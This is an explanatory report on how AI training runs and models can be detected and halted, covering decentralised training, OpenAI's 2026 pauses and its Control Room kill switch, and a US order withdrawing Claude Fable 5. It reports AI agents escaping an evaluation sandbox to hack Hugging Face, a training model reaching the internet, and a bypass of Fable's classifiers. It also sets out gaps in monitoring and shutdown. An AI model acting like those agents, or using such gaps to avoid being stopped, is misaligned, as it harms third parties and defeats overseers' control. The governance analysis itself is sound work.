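# Detecting and halting AI training runs and models when the computing is spread out

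## What it means to detect or halt a training run or a model

Detecting and halting AI systems is a problem in AI governance, the study of how governments, companies and other institutions can steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. A government or developer may want to stop a model's training or use if it concludes that the model is dangerous, because people misuse it or because it behaves in ways nobody intended. To do so, the government or developer must know that the training run or model exists, have authority over it, and control something it depends on, such as chips, electricity or the stored model itself. This is fairly easy when all the computing happens in one large building under one company. It gets harder when the computing is spread across many sites, and harder still when the machines belong to many owners.

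*Shutdownability* is the ability of someone with authority to stop a training run or model soon enough to matter and keep it stopped. *Detectability* is the ability of someone outside the project to learn that a run or model exists, where it is and who is responsible for it. Kryś, Sharma and Egan argue in *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) that new ways of training could erode both.

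### How a training run works

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to predict the next piece of a text. Training is the computation that sets the weights. The developer splits a huge collection of text into batches. For each batch, the chips run the model on the text, compare its predictions with the text that follows, and calculate the gradient, which is how much a small change in each weight would change the error. Software called the optimiser shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the error. This whole process is one step, and a training run repeats it tens of thousands of times or more.

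During training, the software periodically saves a checkpoint, a copy of the weights and the state of the training process. Developers do this mainly because hardware breaks. Meta reported 419 hardware failures in 54 days, or nearly eight a day, while training Llama 3.1-405B on 16,384 chips (cited in Rahman 2026, *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*). After a crash, the operator loads the latest checkpoint and resumes training. An operator can use the same file to resume training after somebody else has ordered a stop.

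Inference is the use of the finished weights to produce output. The chips only run the model forward, and the weights don't change. Inference needs far less hardware per copy than training does. According to Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, a leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs (the processors on which most AI work runs) to train, but a cluster of only a few can run it afterwards. Barnett and Rahman both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, whose researchers have proposed an international ban on large training runs, so they are not neutral on the subject. The hardware gap between training and running a model is widely accepted, though, and much of what follows depends on it.

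### What "shutting down" can mean

The mildest way to halt a training run is to pause it. The chips stop, the latest checkpoint stays on disk, and the developer loses the work done since that checkpoint and the time the hardware sits idle. Ending a run is physically the same, except that someone has decided not to resume it. An outsider who sees a data centre's power use drop cannot tell whether a run has been paused or ended.

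To prevent a halted run from restarting, an authority also has to control every checkpoint, or every cluster large enough to continue from one, because a developer that loses one cluster may be able to rent another. A checkpoint is also a usable model. If a run stops nine-tenths of the way through, the weights at that point work somewhat less well than the developer had hoped, but they do work, so an order to halt training does not settle what happens to the partly trained model.

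How hard it is to stop inference depends almost entirely on who has the weights. If only the developer has them, it can switch off its own service. If the weights are public (an "open-weight" model), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) observe in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that a single copy needs so little computing that it is extremely difficult to find out which computers are running it. Thieves may also have copies, and they have less to fear from a regulator than a licensed company does. Kryś and colleagues add, however, that serving a large model to many users still takes specialised chips, which mostly sit in large clusters and cost more than most people can pay. An authority can therefore intervene at those clusters even when the weights are public, which gives it some hope of stopping a mass service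 but much less of stopping one person with one server.

In the most demanding sense, halting a model means deleting every copy of its weights, and Barnett calls verifying this an unsolved problem. Ordinary training puts copies of the weights on many chips and saves numerous checkpoints. Even the largest open models have weights of only about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Tamper-proof logs would help, but an attacker can sometimes reconstruct weights from a chip's physical emissions, and the developer is in the best position to try. A company could therefore delete every copy in good faith and still be unable to prove it to a rival state. Barnett concludes that governments should prevent dangerous models from being trained, since containing one afterwards would require monitoring even small clusters.

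The kind of halt an authority needs therefore depends on whether a dangerous model already exists and how far it has spread. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, distinguish the capacities to restrict training, inference and post-training, which is further training that makes a raw model more capable or specialised. Once a dangerous model exists, measures aimed only at training are much less relevant. They write that, in an emergency, shutting down a system that runs only in data centres is relatively straightforward technically. They are unsure that any method would work on a system that has spread across personal computers, and the candidates they list for further research include switching off parts of the electrical grid and using electromagnetic pulse weapons to disable electronics over a wide area.

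A model's resistance to shutdown, where it acts to keep itself running, is a problem with its behavior and is separate from the layout of the infrastructure it runs on.

### What there is to detect

Someone can learn that a run exists, where it is, or who answers for it without learning the other two. A satellite image may show a new data centre and its owner may be on record, but Sastry and colleagues point out that finding the building does not identify the models inside it. Most data centres also host ordinary computing, so somebody would have to separate out the AI work, and the owner would have to monitor and report it, which raises privacy concerns. A group might also announce a run on a public website while nobody outside the group knows where the machines are.

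Large training sites are much easier to locate than small ones. Kryś and colleagues put the power demand of the largest runs in 2025 at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and Rahman argues that power-grid monitoring and satellite imagery make sites of that size impossible to hide. He contrasts them with a node equivalent to 16 Nvidia H100 chips. Such a node draws about 11 kilowatts before cooling, roughly the demand of nine households, based on the H100 power figure used in Long's *Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (2024). Its heat and electricity use would not reveal it. Rahman notes that even inspectors inside the site might be unable to prove that the machines belonged to a larger run.

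Legal action depends on establishing responsibility, because an order must be addressed to someone. If dozens of owners each run a small share of the work, an investigator who finds one of them has found only one share. Officials can also fail at the more basic first level, which is knowing that a run or model exists. Barnett warns that without visibility into AI development, a developer could train and release a dangerous model before any government knew about it.

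### Why regulators looked to hardware

The established way to deal with these difficulties is to monitor and control the chips. Sastry, Heim and 17 colleagues from OpenAI, universities and research institutes made the fullest case for this in 2024. They compared computing power, or "compute", with the other ingredients of AI, chiefly data and algorithms, and found four properties that make compute the best place to intervene.

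Compute is detectable because large-scale training takes thousands of chips, in buildings that can cover several football fields and need heavy power and cooling. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023. Compute is excludable because whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, most simply by unplugging the network cable or power cord, whereas nobody can recall an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable because a regulator can count chips and look up their speed. The chips also come from a handful of firms. Taiwan's TSMC produced the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, on machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia held more than 90 per cent of the market for designing data-centre GPUs.

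In the same comparison, a finished model scored low on both detectability and quantifiability. Sastry and colleagues therefore wanted regulators to act during development as well as deployment, while the project still depends on large physical infrastructure. They did not claim that the method was complete, since someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial facility, and some specialised models are dangerous without needing much compute.

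The argument holds for chips in general, but the part about detectability assumes that the chips used for a training run are all in one place. This was a reasonable assumption because they had to exchange enormous amounts of data at every step.

### Centralised, distributed and decentralised training

Developers have since found ways around that requirement. Policy debates often use "distributed" and "decentralised" as if they meant the same thing, so Kryś and colleagues propose a vocabulary for the resulting training runs that sorts them by the number of locations and the number of parties.

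| | Where the computing happens | Who coordinates | Their example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised | One site | One organisation | Grok 3 (xAI) |
| Distributed | Several distant sites | One organisation | GPT-4.5 (OpenAI) |
| Decentralised | Many sites | Many contributors, no central coordinator | INTELLECT-1 (Prime Intellect) |

Large companies have reason to distribute training across several smaller sites because permits and electricity for one enormous site are hard to get. The startups behind decentralised training mostly want to break large companies' hold on AI and aim for models that a community builds and owns.

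Distributed training uses more sites, but an authority can still send an order to the one company in charge. Fully decentralised training would have no such company. Kryś and colleagues describe a peer-to-peer network in which the participating computers start and coordinate tasks among themselves and check one another's work cryptographically. The network is *permissionless*, meaning that new members can join without anyone's approval. If a machine fails, the others reorganise and continue. Such a network has no obvious place to intervene and nobody obviously accountable, whether it is training a model or running one. It would also be hard to detect. When Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, on machines on several continents, the participants synchronised only once every 38 minutes, and they could have lengthened or shifted those intervals to obscure any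 pattern in the traffic.

Kryś and colleagues acknowledge that no training protocol had become fully decentralised by 2025. Their slides for the paper mark the absence of a central coordinator as "to be achieved" and AI that nobody can shut down as "speculative". Kryś and colleagues distinguish two kinds of centre, a server that all model updates pass through and an organisation that assigns work and monitors the machines. A run can accept outside contributors and still have either or both. INTELLECT-1 is therefore better evidence that strangers' computers can train a model together than that nobody can shut such a run down.

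People who build decentralised training systems also worry that the models will be hard to stop. Alexander Long of Pluralis Research, a company that develops such systems, named this the "No-Off Problem". A few people can shut down a centralised model by cutting its power, but a model that runs on many participants' machines keeps operating as long as enough of them stay online to hold it. Stopping it therefore requires the participants to withdraw at roughly the same time. If the network pays them in proportion to the model's value, they have a reason to stay, and newcomers have a reason to replace those who leave. The one emergency measure Long sees is for outsiders to join a training run and ruin it with false updates. This works only while the network checks contributions imperfectly, and developers of these networks are trying to improve the checks.

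Long nevertheless argues that his approach would lower the overall risk from AI, because the training methods and data would be public and no single company would hold the power. His argument depends on models whose full weights no participant could ever extract, and he left the technical design of such a system to later work. Even if such a system worked, it would prevent an authority from seizing the weights as well as preventing others from stealing them or modifying them privately.

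### Training with little communication

Most of this relies on low-communication training. In ordinary data-parallel training, the developer runs several copies of the model, called replicas, at the same time. Each replica works on a different part of the data, and all of them average their results after every step. This keeps the replicas identical but requires a lot of network traffic. In an example from Kryś and colleagues, a step takes 4 seconds and an exchange over the internet takes 60, so the chips compute for only 6.25 per cent of the time.

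Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, a paper from Google DeepMind, showed that the replicas can go much longer without contact. A round of their method works like this:

1. Each of *k* workers, a worker being a group of chips in one place, receives the same weights θ and its own share of the training data.
2. Each worker trains its copy alone for *H* steps, typically 500, with an ordinary optimiser. The copies drift apart.
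3. Each worker calculates how far its weights have moved, θ − θᵢ, and sends that difference. The average over all workers is Δ = (1/*k*) Σ (θ − θᵢ).
4. A second, "outer" optimiser treats Δ as if it were a gradient, updates the shared weights and sends them back to every worker for the next round.

In the main experiment, eight workers trained a model of 150 million weights that had already gone through 24,000 steps of conventional training. The resulting model predicted text slightly better than one trained conventionally with the same amount of computation (a perplexity of 15.02 against 15.30, where lower is better), and the workers communicated 500 times less. Communicating every 1,000 steps instead of every 50 raised perplexity by only 2.9 per cent. Workers could also drop out or join partway through. The paper showed that the method could work, but the largest model it tested had 400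 million weights, far fewer than leading models had even then, so it did not show whether the method works at larger scales.

Replicas that exchange updates less often can use much slower connections. For a model of 10 billion weights, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), one full exchange is 20 gigabytes, or 160 gigabits. If a step takes 5 seconds and the replicas exchange after every step, each needs a connection of 32 gigabits per second, which requires data-centre equipment. If they exchange every 500 steps, they have 2,500 seconds, about 42 minutes, and 64 megabits per second is enough. An average American broadband connection in April 2026 received 310 megabits per second and sent 57, according to figures that Rahman quotes. The example assumes that the transfer runs in the background while the chips keep computing, and it leaves out compression. Rahman's model of such runs assumes that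 developers can shrink the updates 150-fold, which would reduce the 64 megabits per second to less than one.

This reduces the need for replicas to be near one another, but the chips within each replica still exchange data constantly. *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025), a later study of the same method, describes the ideal arrangement as training each replica on chips that share a location and a fast network. Developers can therefore split a run into pieces the size of a replica, but splitting it further requires additional techniques and loses some efficiency.

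Spreading a training run across many sites does not reduce the computation it needs. The standard estimate for the arithmetic in a run is 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* the number of word fragments in the training text, wherever the chips are. In practice a scattered run needs more hardware, because averaging copies of the model that have drifted apart wastes some of their work. Rahman estimates that a large run over 100-megabit connections costs about three times as much as the same run in one place. Of the four properties of compute, low-communication training mainly weakens detectability, since it removes the need for one conspicuous site. Authorities can still exclude people from chips, but they have to do it at every site. They can still count chips, though a developer may split a run into parts that each stay below a legal threshold, a practice known as compute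 structuring. Chip-making remains concentrated, so Kryś and colleagues expect export controls to remain effective and the largest companies to keep their lead.

The method also makes a lasting halt harder to achieve. In its basic form, every worker holds the complete weights and the state of its own optimiser, so each site is in effect a checkpoint. Closing seven of eight sites leaves a whole model at the eighth, at most a few hundred steps behind.

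Developers can spread post-training across scattered machines even more easily. When they train a model to reason by reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a problem, a scoring rule grades them, and the weights are updated only occasionally. Kryś and colleagues put the ratio of forward runs to weight updates at up to 1,000 to 1. A contributor who only generates attempts needs no fast connection, and an Apple desktop computer with 512 gigabytes of memory can do this for a model as large as DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. An outside observer would see that computer performing inference, so it would be a poor place to look for signs of training.

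### Control points

A control point is anything a run or a model depends on that a person or an authority can withhold. Barnett and colleagues list dozens of possible interventions, from measures at chip factories to the tracking of individual researchers, and most of them act on one of the following control points.

- Chips: a seller can refuse to supply them, a cloud company can stop renting them out, and an owner can switch them off. They are a strong control point for training, which needs thousands, and a weak one for inference, which may need a handful.
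- Power: the operator of a site or its electricity supplier can cut it, and at a single large site that stops everything at once. For machines in private homes the equivalent would be a blackout.
- Network: without it the replicas cannot merge, although each can go on training alone. Rahman considers limits on bandwidth impractical, because a scattered run can live on the connections that households already have.
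- Coordinating software: many runs depend on a server that collects and averages the updates. *DiPaCo* (2024), which builds on DiLoCo, describes a central server in exactly this role, and whoever controls it can stop the merging. Peer-to-peer designs aim to do without it.
- Checkpoints and weights: control over them decides whether a halted run can resume and whether a withdrawn model can return. Each additional holder of a copy weakens that control.
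- Staff: engineers can refuse to continue a run, or report it. Rahman expects whistleblowing to work better against scattered runs than against concentrated ones, because hundreds of sites need more people to install and maintain them.
- Money: hardware on this scale costs millions or billions of dollars and leaves records that financial investigators can follow. Where a network pays its contributors, an authority that could interrupt the payments would also remove their main reason to keep the machines running.

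## OpenAI's shutdown system and its training pauses in 2026

OpenAI has its models' weights, writes the software and decides who may use the machines. With nearly every means of control in its hands, it should find halting a model about as easy as anyone could. It had several reasons to try in 2026. It paused parts of its training in the summer and again in September, and in November it announced a central system for stopping its research models within 35 seconds.

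### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 a group of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and data sets for other developers. An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a command line or a web browser. The attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, the company found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own. They had been in an internal cybersecurity evaluation, according to CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research*. They also hacked four other services, which OpenAI did not name, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026).

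OpenAI therefore learned that its own models were responsible nine days after the attack began and a week after it ended. By then the break-in had been public for four days. Hugging Face knew about the intrusion but could not switch off the agents' machines, while OpenAI could have done so at any time but did not yet know that it should. A faster off switch would not have helped, because the attack was over before OpenAI connected it with its own evaluation.

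Part of the explanation is probably that OpenAI was not monitoring everything it ran. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), a statement from 18 August, the company had concentrated its monitoring on the models its own staff were using and on its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, which it considered the riskiest. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. A cybersecurity evaluation falls into neither group, so the agents may well have been unmonitored.

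### What OpenAI paused

OpenAI had already halted one model that summer, on a smaller scale. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 20 July 2026) describes how the company let some of its staff use a model trained for very long tasks. The model failed in ways that tests run before staff had access did not catch, so OpenAI withdrew access, wrote new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access.

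OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident was much broader. It paused inference with its most advanced models in its research clusters for every run that could execute code or use tools that reach the internet. This interrupted training as well as testing, because models can run programs during reinforcement learning. OpenAI fairly quickly restored code execution with tighter restrictions, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could resume.

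OpenAI said preliminary tests of Astra, a model then in development, could not rule out that it had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in the company's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework. A model reaches this level if, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets from beginning to end. OpenAI also said that Astra had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. On 7 August the company paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). Eleven days later, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting to move to more secure environments, with safety research given priority.

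By then OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, have testers attack them, and extend its monitoring. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold while smaller runs and evaluations went ahead. The hold ended on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026). It was the simplest halt in the series because the run had not begun, so there was no partly trained model to secure.

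The next pause came within a month. On 20 September a model in training got onto the live internet. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused all other training, evaluation and tool-using inference for its most capable models, as the Press Trust of India reported at the time. Training resumed at most eleven days later, on 1 October, with the models cut off from the internet, according to The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель*.

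OpenAI resumed work after each of these halts, so it had evidently kept the weights and checkpoints it needed. It had always intended to resume. OpenAI wrote in *Pacing our model development* that "the point is not to stop progress" but to make sure that its ability to understand and secure its models keeps up.

### Where the computing went

OpenAI also released figures on how it reallocated its computing during the slowdown. In one week, the allocation to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent.

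These are percentages of different totals, so they do not show directly how much of the freed capacity went to other models. If the two categories made up all the computing in question, the other models' gain would have equalled the loss if Astra-class models had previously held about 22.5 per cent of it. If Astra's share was larger, some of the freed capacity went unused or to another purpose. If it was smaller, the other models gained more than Astra lost. In either case, OpenAI gave other models more computing while it was cutting Astra's.

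Halting one run need not reduce the total amount of AI computing, because the chips are general enough that a company can move them to another model within days. This makes a pause cheaper for the developer and probably easier to agree to, but harder to verify from outside. An observer who measured a data centre's electricity use might see almost no change. A government that wanted less training overall would have to order a reduction in total training, because a company could obey an order against one named model and keep using every chip.

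OpenAI decided for itself what to pause. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, the company's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that two members of Congress introduced within days of the incident, would give the federal government authority of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz, a commentator on AI, called it "excellent" that OpenAI was willing to pause at least some development, but he doubted that the company could solve the larger problem while it treated the matter as practical engineering.

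### How Control Room works

During the summer OpenAI had to work through its research workloads individually. On 9 November it announced a more general method. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central service that keeps track of every research job that draws output from a model and can cut off that output. The service works as follows, according to the step-by-step account in ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026):

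1. A researcher starts a job, such as a reinforcement learning experiment, an evaluation or the processing of a large data set. The job's code registers with Control Room and receives an identification number.
2. When the job needs output from a model, its code sends a request, together with that number, to an inference engine, which runs the model on GPUs.
3. The engine asks Control Room whether this job may continue. If it may, the model generates its output and the engine returns it to the job.
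4. To stop the job, a person or a monitoring system sends Control Room an instruction with the job's number, and Control Room marks the job as stopped.
5. The next time the job asks for output, Control Room refuses permission and the engine generates nothing.

A job may use several models at once, and the refusal applies to every engine that receives requests under its number.

Registration is useful even if nobody stops the job. A job that uses a model as an agent must have an approved safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that an activity is acceptably safe, according to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026). OpenAI therefore has a record of which jobs are using its models and why it allowed the agentic ones. The Insider reports that the company also checks continually for models running outside the system. In July, OpenAI lacked a reliable way to connect trouble elsewhere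 with a job on its own machines. A register like this should make that easier, but only if somebody has a reason to look.

OpenAI says all output stops within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop. The delay occurs because each engine can cache a permission from the central service and reuse it for a short time. The engines handle so many requests that checking with the service for each one would be too slow. OpenAI wants to reduce the delay to zero, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds*.

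The system is also fail-closed, meaning that if Control Room goes down, whether through a fault or an attack, the engines refuse all requests until it returns. When OpenAI announced the system, this already applied to research on its most advanced models, and the company planned to extend it to the rest within days. An ordinary software fault can therefore stop a large part of the company's research. Letting the engines keep running when Control Room fails would avoid those interruptions, but the company would then have no off switch during an outage.

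OpenAI put the stop command in the inference layer, which every request for a model's output has to pass through. It decided against putting the command in the code of each research job because many researchers write that code and change it often, so a safeguard there could easily go missing or stop working. The inference layer has far fewer pieces of software, they are much alike, and a central team maintains them. Raj notes that OpenAI did not extend Control Room to its services for customers, because those already run on more centralised infrastructure with their own means of taking a model down.

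Control can be hard even inside one company when many people run their own work in their own way. OpenAI solved this by placing the control at the one thing all those jobs needed. The engines can be in different buildings, and a refusal should work as well at a distant site as at a nearby one. However, OpenAI must run every engine, because someone with a copy of the weights and their own hardware can run the model without going through Control Room.

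### Time to detect, decide and stop

The 35 seconds cover only the last part of a halt. Someone first has to discover a problem and then decide to act, and OpenAI gives much longer times for both steps.

| Interval | Begins when | Ends when | OpenAI's figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | Something goes wrong | The developer learns of it | Nine days in July; 15 minutes to an alert in September |
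| Time to decide | The developer learns of it | Someone orders a stop | Up to 30 minutes for the most serious alerts |
| Time to stop | Someone orders a stop | The model produces no more output | Up to 35 seconds |

Detection improved between July and September because of a monitoring system with several layers, which OpenAI described on 29 October in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). Simple detectors look for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Other models then read its reasoning and tool use, and an investigating agent can reconstruct a longer chain of events before the system alerts a person. The first-layer detectors produce many false alarms by design. OpenAI also passes on a random 5 per cent of what they clear to check what they miss, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. The most advanced reinforcement learning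 runs go straight to review by another model.

OpenAI tested the new system by replaying recorded activity from July. The system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents escaped their test environment and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. That would have left ample time to stop them. But OpenAI ran this test itself, on an attack it had already studied closely, and a new attack might look quite different.

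The September incident is better evidence because nobody knew in advance what the monitors would have to find. The monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the training run was still going. But this is only one case, and it doesn't show how many incidents the monitors miss.

Detection could also be slower than these figures suggest. The reviewing model checks an advanced reinforcement learning run at the end of each of the agent's turns and whenever the agent condenses its earlier work to free up memory, but an agent can do a lot in one long turn. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes, which suggests that the gaps have sometimes been longer.

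In August, OpenAI set a rule for the second interval. If the monitors find a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the system pages the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A team that cannot decide should therefore pause it. OpenAI also aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors flagging something worrying. If both steps take their full time, about an hour passes before the order to stop, and the 35 seconds make up roughly 1 per cent of the total.

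Automating the decision would save far more time. A monitoring system can send the order to Control Room itself, so for some alerts the decision may take almost no time. But the monitor could mistakenly stop harmless work, and if it does so often, researchers will press for a higher threshold. CIOL notes that OpenAI has not said how often it has used Control Room to end a job or how many of those stops were false alarms. Those figures would be more useful for judging the system than its speed.

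Where people still decide on a shutdown, someone has to be available. Alex Goryachev, who writes about the governance of AI agents, suggests two questions for any organisation that runs them: who may stop an agent outside business hours, and when did the organisation last test the whole procedure from beginning to end? He regards an untested shutdown plan as no more than a belief.

Monitoring also takes a lot of computing. OpenAI estimates that it adds about 20 per cent to the inference computing being monitored. In August the company required it for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, Astra's predecessor, and for all tool-using inference with Astra. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* points out that the company did not say what share of its total computing this covers. A rich developer with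 a recent embarrassment may accept the extra computing, but it is much less clear that volunteers or small firms would.

### What a stop leaves running

Nearly everything known about Control Room comes from OpenAI. CIOL notes that the company has not published independent tests of how the system performs under different conditions. The claim of 35 seconds is plausible, since the mechanism is simple and OpenAI has given a specific reason for the delay, but outsiders cannot confirm it.

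A stop also leaves the job's own code running until someone ends the process. The code can no longer get output from a model, so an agent cannot make further decisions. One advantage of this design is that it does not rely on a faulty or compromised job to shut itself down. The stop does not delete the model's weights or checkpoints, so OpenAI can resume the work by allowing the job to continue or registering a new one.

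Control Room also depends on the hardware it runs on. Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, warned in 2025 that most safety work is done in software, on the assumption that the machines will behave as intended and that someone can shut them down. He wanted real-time kill switches built into the computing clusters, according to TechRadar's *Future AI infrastructure will need kill switches built directly into the hardware*. OpenAI can still cut the power as a cruder fallback, as long as it controls its data centres.

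Control Room's most important limit as a way to control training is that it acts on inference, and a large part of training involves none. In pretraining, the first stage in making a language model, the model learns from existing text without generating any, so the run doesn't need to send requests to an inference engine. If Control Room works only by refusing such requests, it can't stop pretraining, though it could block the tests that developers usually run now and then by having the model answer questions.

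OpenAI can stop a pretraining run by other means, such as canceling the job or shutting down the cluster. But the 35-second limit and the fail-closed design would not apply, and a Control Room outage that froze every agent in the company would presumably not interrupt pretraining. Reinforcement learning, however, depends on inference, without which the model soon has nothing new to learn from.

This gap matters little for the danger that led OpenAI to build the system, because a model in pretraining has no tools and produces no output it could use to attack anyone. The gap matters much more to a government that wants to prevent a dangerous model from being created, because the developer already has the weights by the time the model makes its first request to an inference engine.

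## The US order that took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026

A month before the Hugging Face incident, the US government made another developer, Anthropic, withdraw two models. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 had been out for three days when the Department of Commerce sent its order on 12 June 2026, and both were offline within hours. Detecting the models was easy because Anthropic had announced them. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that Anthropic had also tested Fable 5 with the government beforehand and received approval to release it.

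Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. Fable 5 was the public version, with classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) to block help with hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to selected partners for defensive security work. Anyone who got around Fable's classifiers might therefore gain access to abilities Anthropic had meant to keep from the public, such as finding unknown flaws in software and writing code to exploit them.

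### The order

Researchers at Amazon found a way past some of Fable's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government learned of the researchers' report, and accounts of what followed differ. According to Rozenshtein's *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or pull the model and that the company refused. A source familiar with Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the company had 90 minutes to pull the model and had not been told earlier of a national security threat.

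The letter, signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, arrived at 5:21 p.m. Washington time. It was an "is informed" letter, which the department's Bureau of Industry and Security uses to tell one company, in confidence, that it needs a licence for a particular export. Such letters take effect at once and need no public consultation. This one required Anthropic to get a licence before sending either model abroad or releasing it to a "foreign person" anywhere. The term covers people who are neither US citizens nor lawful permanent residents, so the order applied to some of Anthropic's staff in the United States. The order would stay in force until the bureau revised or rescinded it, and disobeying it could bring criminal and civil penalties, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*.

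Lutnick justified the order by citing an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use or obtain the models, but he did not explain how. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, later told a House committee that the order rested on "our evaluation of the risks of the dissemination of the model". According to S&P Global (2026), he said other departments had not reviewed the order because a letter of this kind doesn't require such a review. The lack of a review helps explain how the government could act three days after the release.

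Anthropic complied but objected publicly. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass, and that this did not justify recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It later reported that every model it tested could produce the same exploit code, including its own much weaker Haiku 4.5. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. Anthropic also conceded that no known safeguard prevents every bypass and that someone would probably find a much broader one eventually. The government's worry was therefore reasonable in principle, even if the Amazon report was weak evidence of a present danger.

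### Why everyone lost access

The order concerned foreigners, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Because the order took effect immediately, the company could comply only by switching both models off for everyone. A service that had already verified its customers' citizenship could have kept serving its American users. Anthropic's other models remained available.

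Customers abroad complained mostly about the lack of warning. The French AI and Digital Council's *Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026) described a unilateral suspension without prior notice and urged European states to reduce their dependence on foreign technology. Sandra Wachter, who studies technology and regulation at Oxford, told Fortune that Europeans had always known about this dependence but had never experienced the kill switch. Users also lost a defensive tool. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported that the withdrawal had weakened allies' cyber capabilities, although the order was meant to prevent cyberattacks.

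A government that suspects immediate danger has a good reason not to give notice, because anyone planning to misuse the model could rush to do so before the shutdown. But hospitals, banks or power companies may come to rely on a model, and halting it abruptly could also cause harm. The order initially made no provision for such users, but Commerce added one after two weeks.

### Whether using a model is an export

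The Commerce Department cited two legal provisions, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the department place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A separate regulation lets it require a licence where an export might reach military intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown found no precedent for using these powers to restrict all foreign persons worldwide.

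The more basic difficulty is that the weights never left Anthropic's servers, and users abroad only sent prompts and got back answers. The bureau had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export if the user does not receive the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring some remote access under export law, which suggests its members thought existing law did not cover that access.

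Commerce could answer that access to a model lets a rival copy it by distillation, which means training a new model on the old one's answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that this argument works. Under the export rules, giving a compiled program to a foreigner in the United States does not count as releasing its source code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct the source code from the program. Rozenshtein suggests another approach, treating dangerous outputs, such as working attack code, as controlled technology. However, the letter named the models and no particular outputs.

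An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order set aside, and Commerce withdrew it a week later. A government that used this method again would face the same objections. Anthropic said it wanted the government to have the power to block unsafe deployments, but under a statute with clear procedures. The AI Kill Switch Act would be one attempt at such a statute.

### How the halt ended

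On 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter that allowed Mythos 5 to return for "certain trusted partners", a group of more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could also use it. Fable 5 stayed offline. Commerce withdrew all the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Anthropic restored access the next day.

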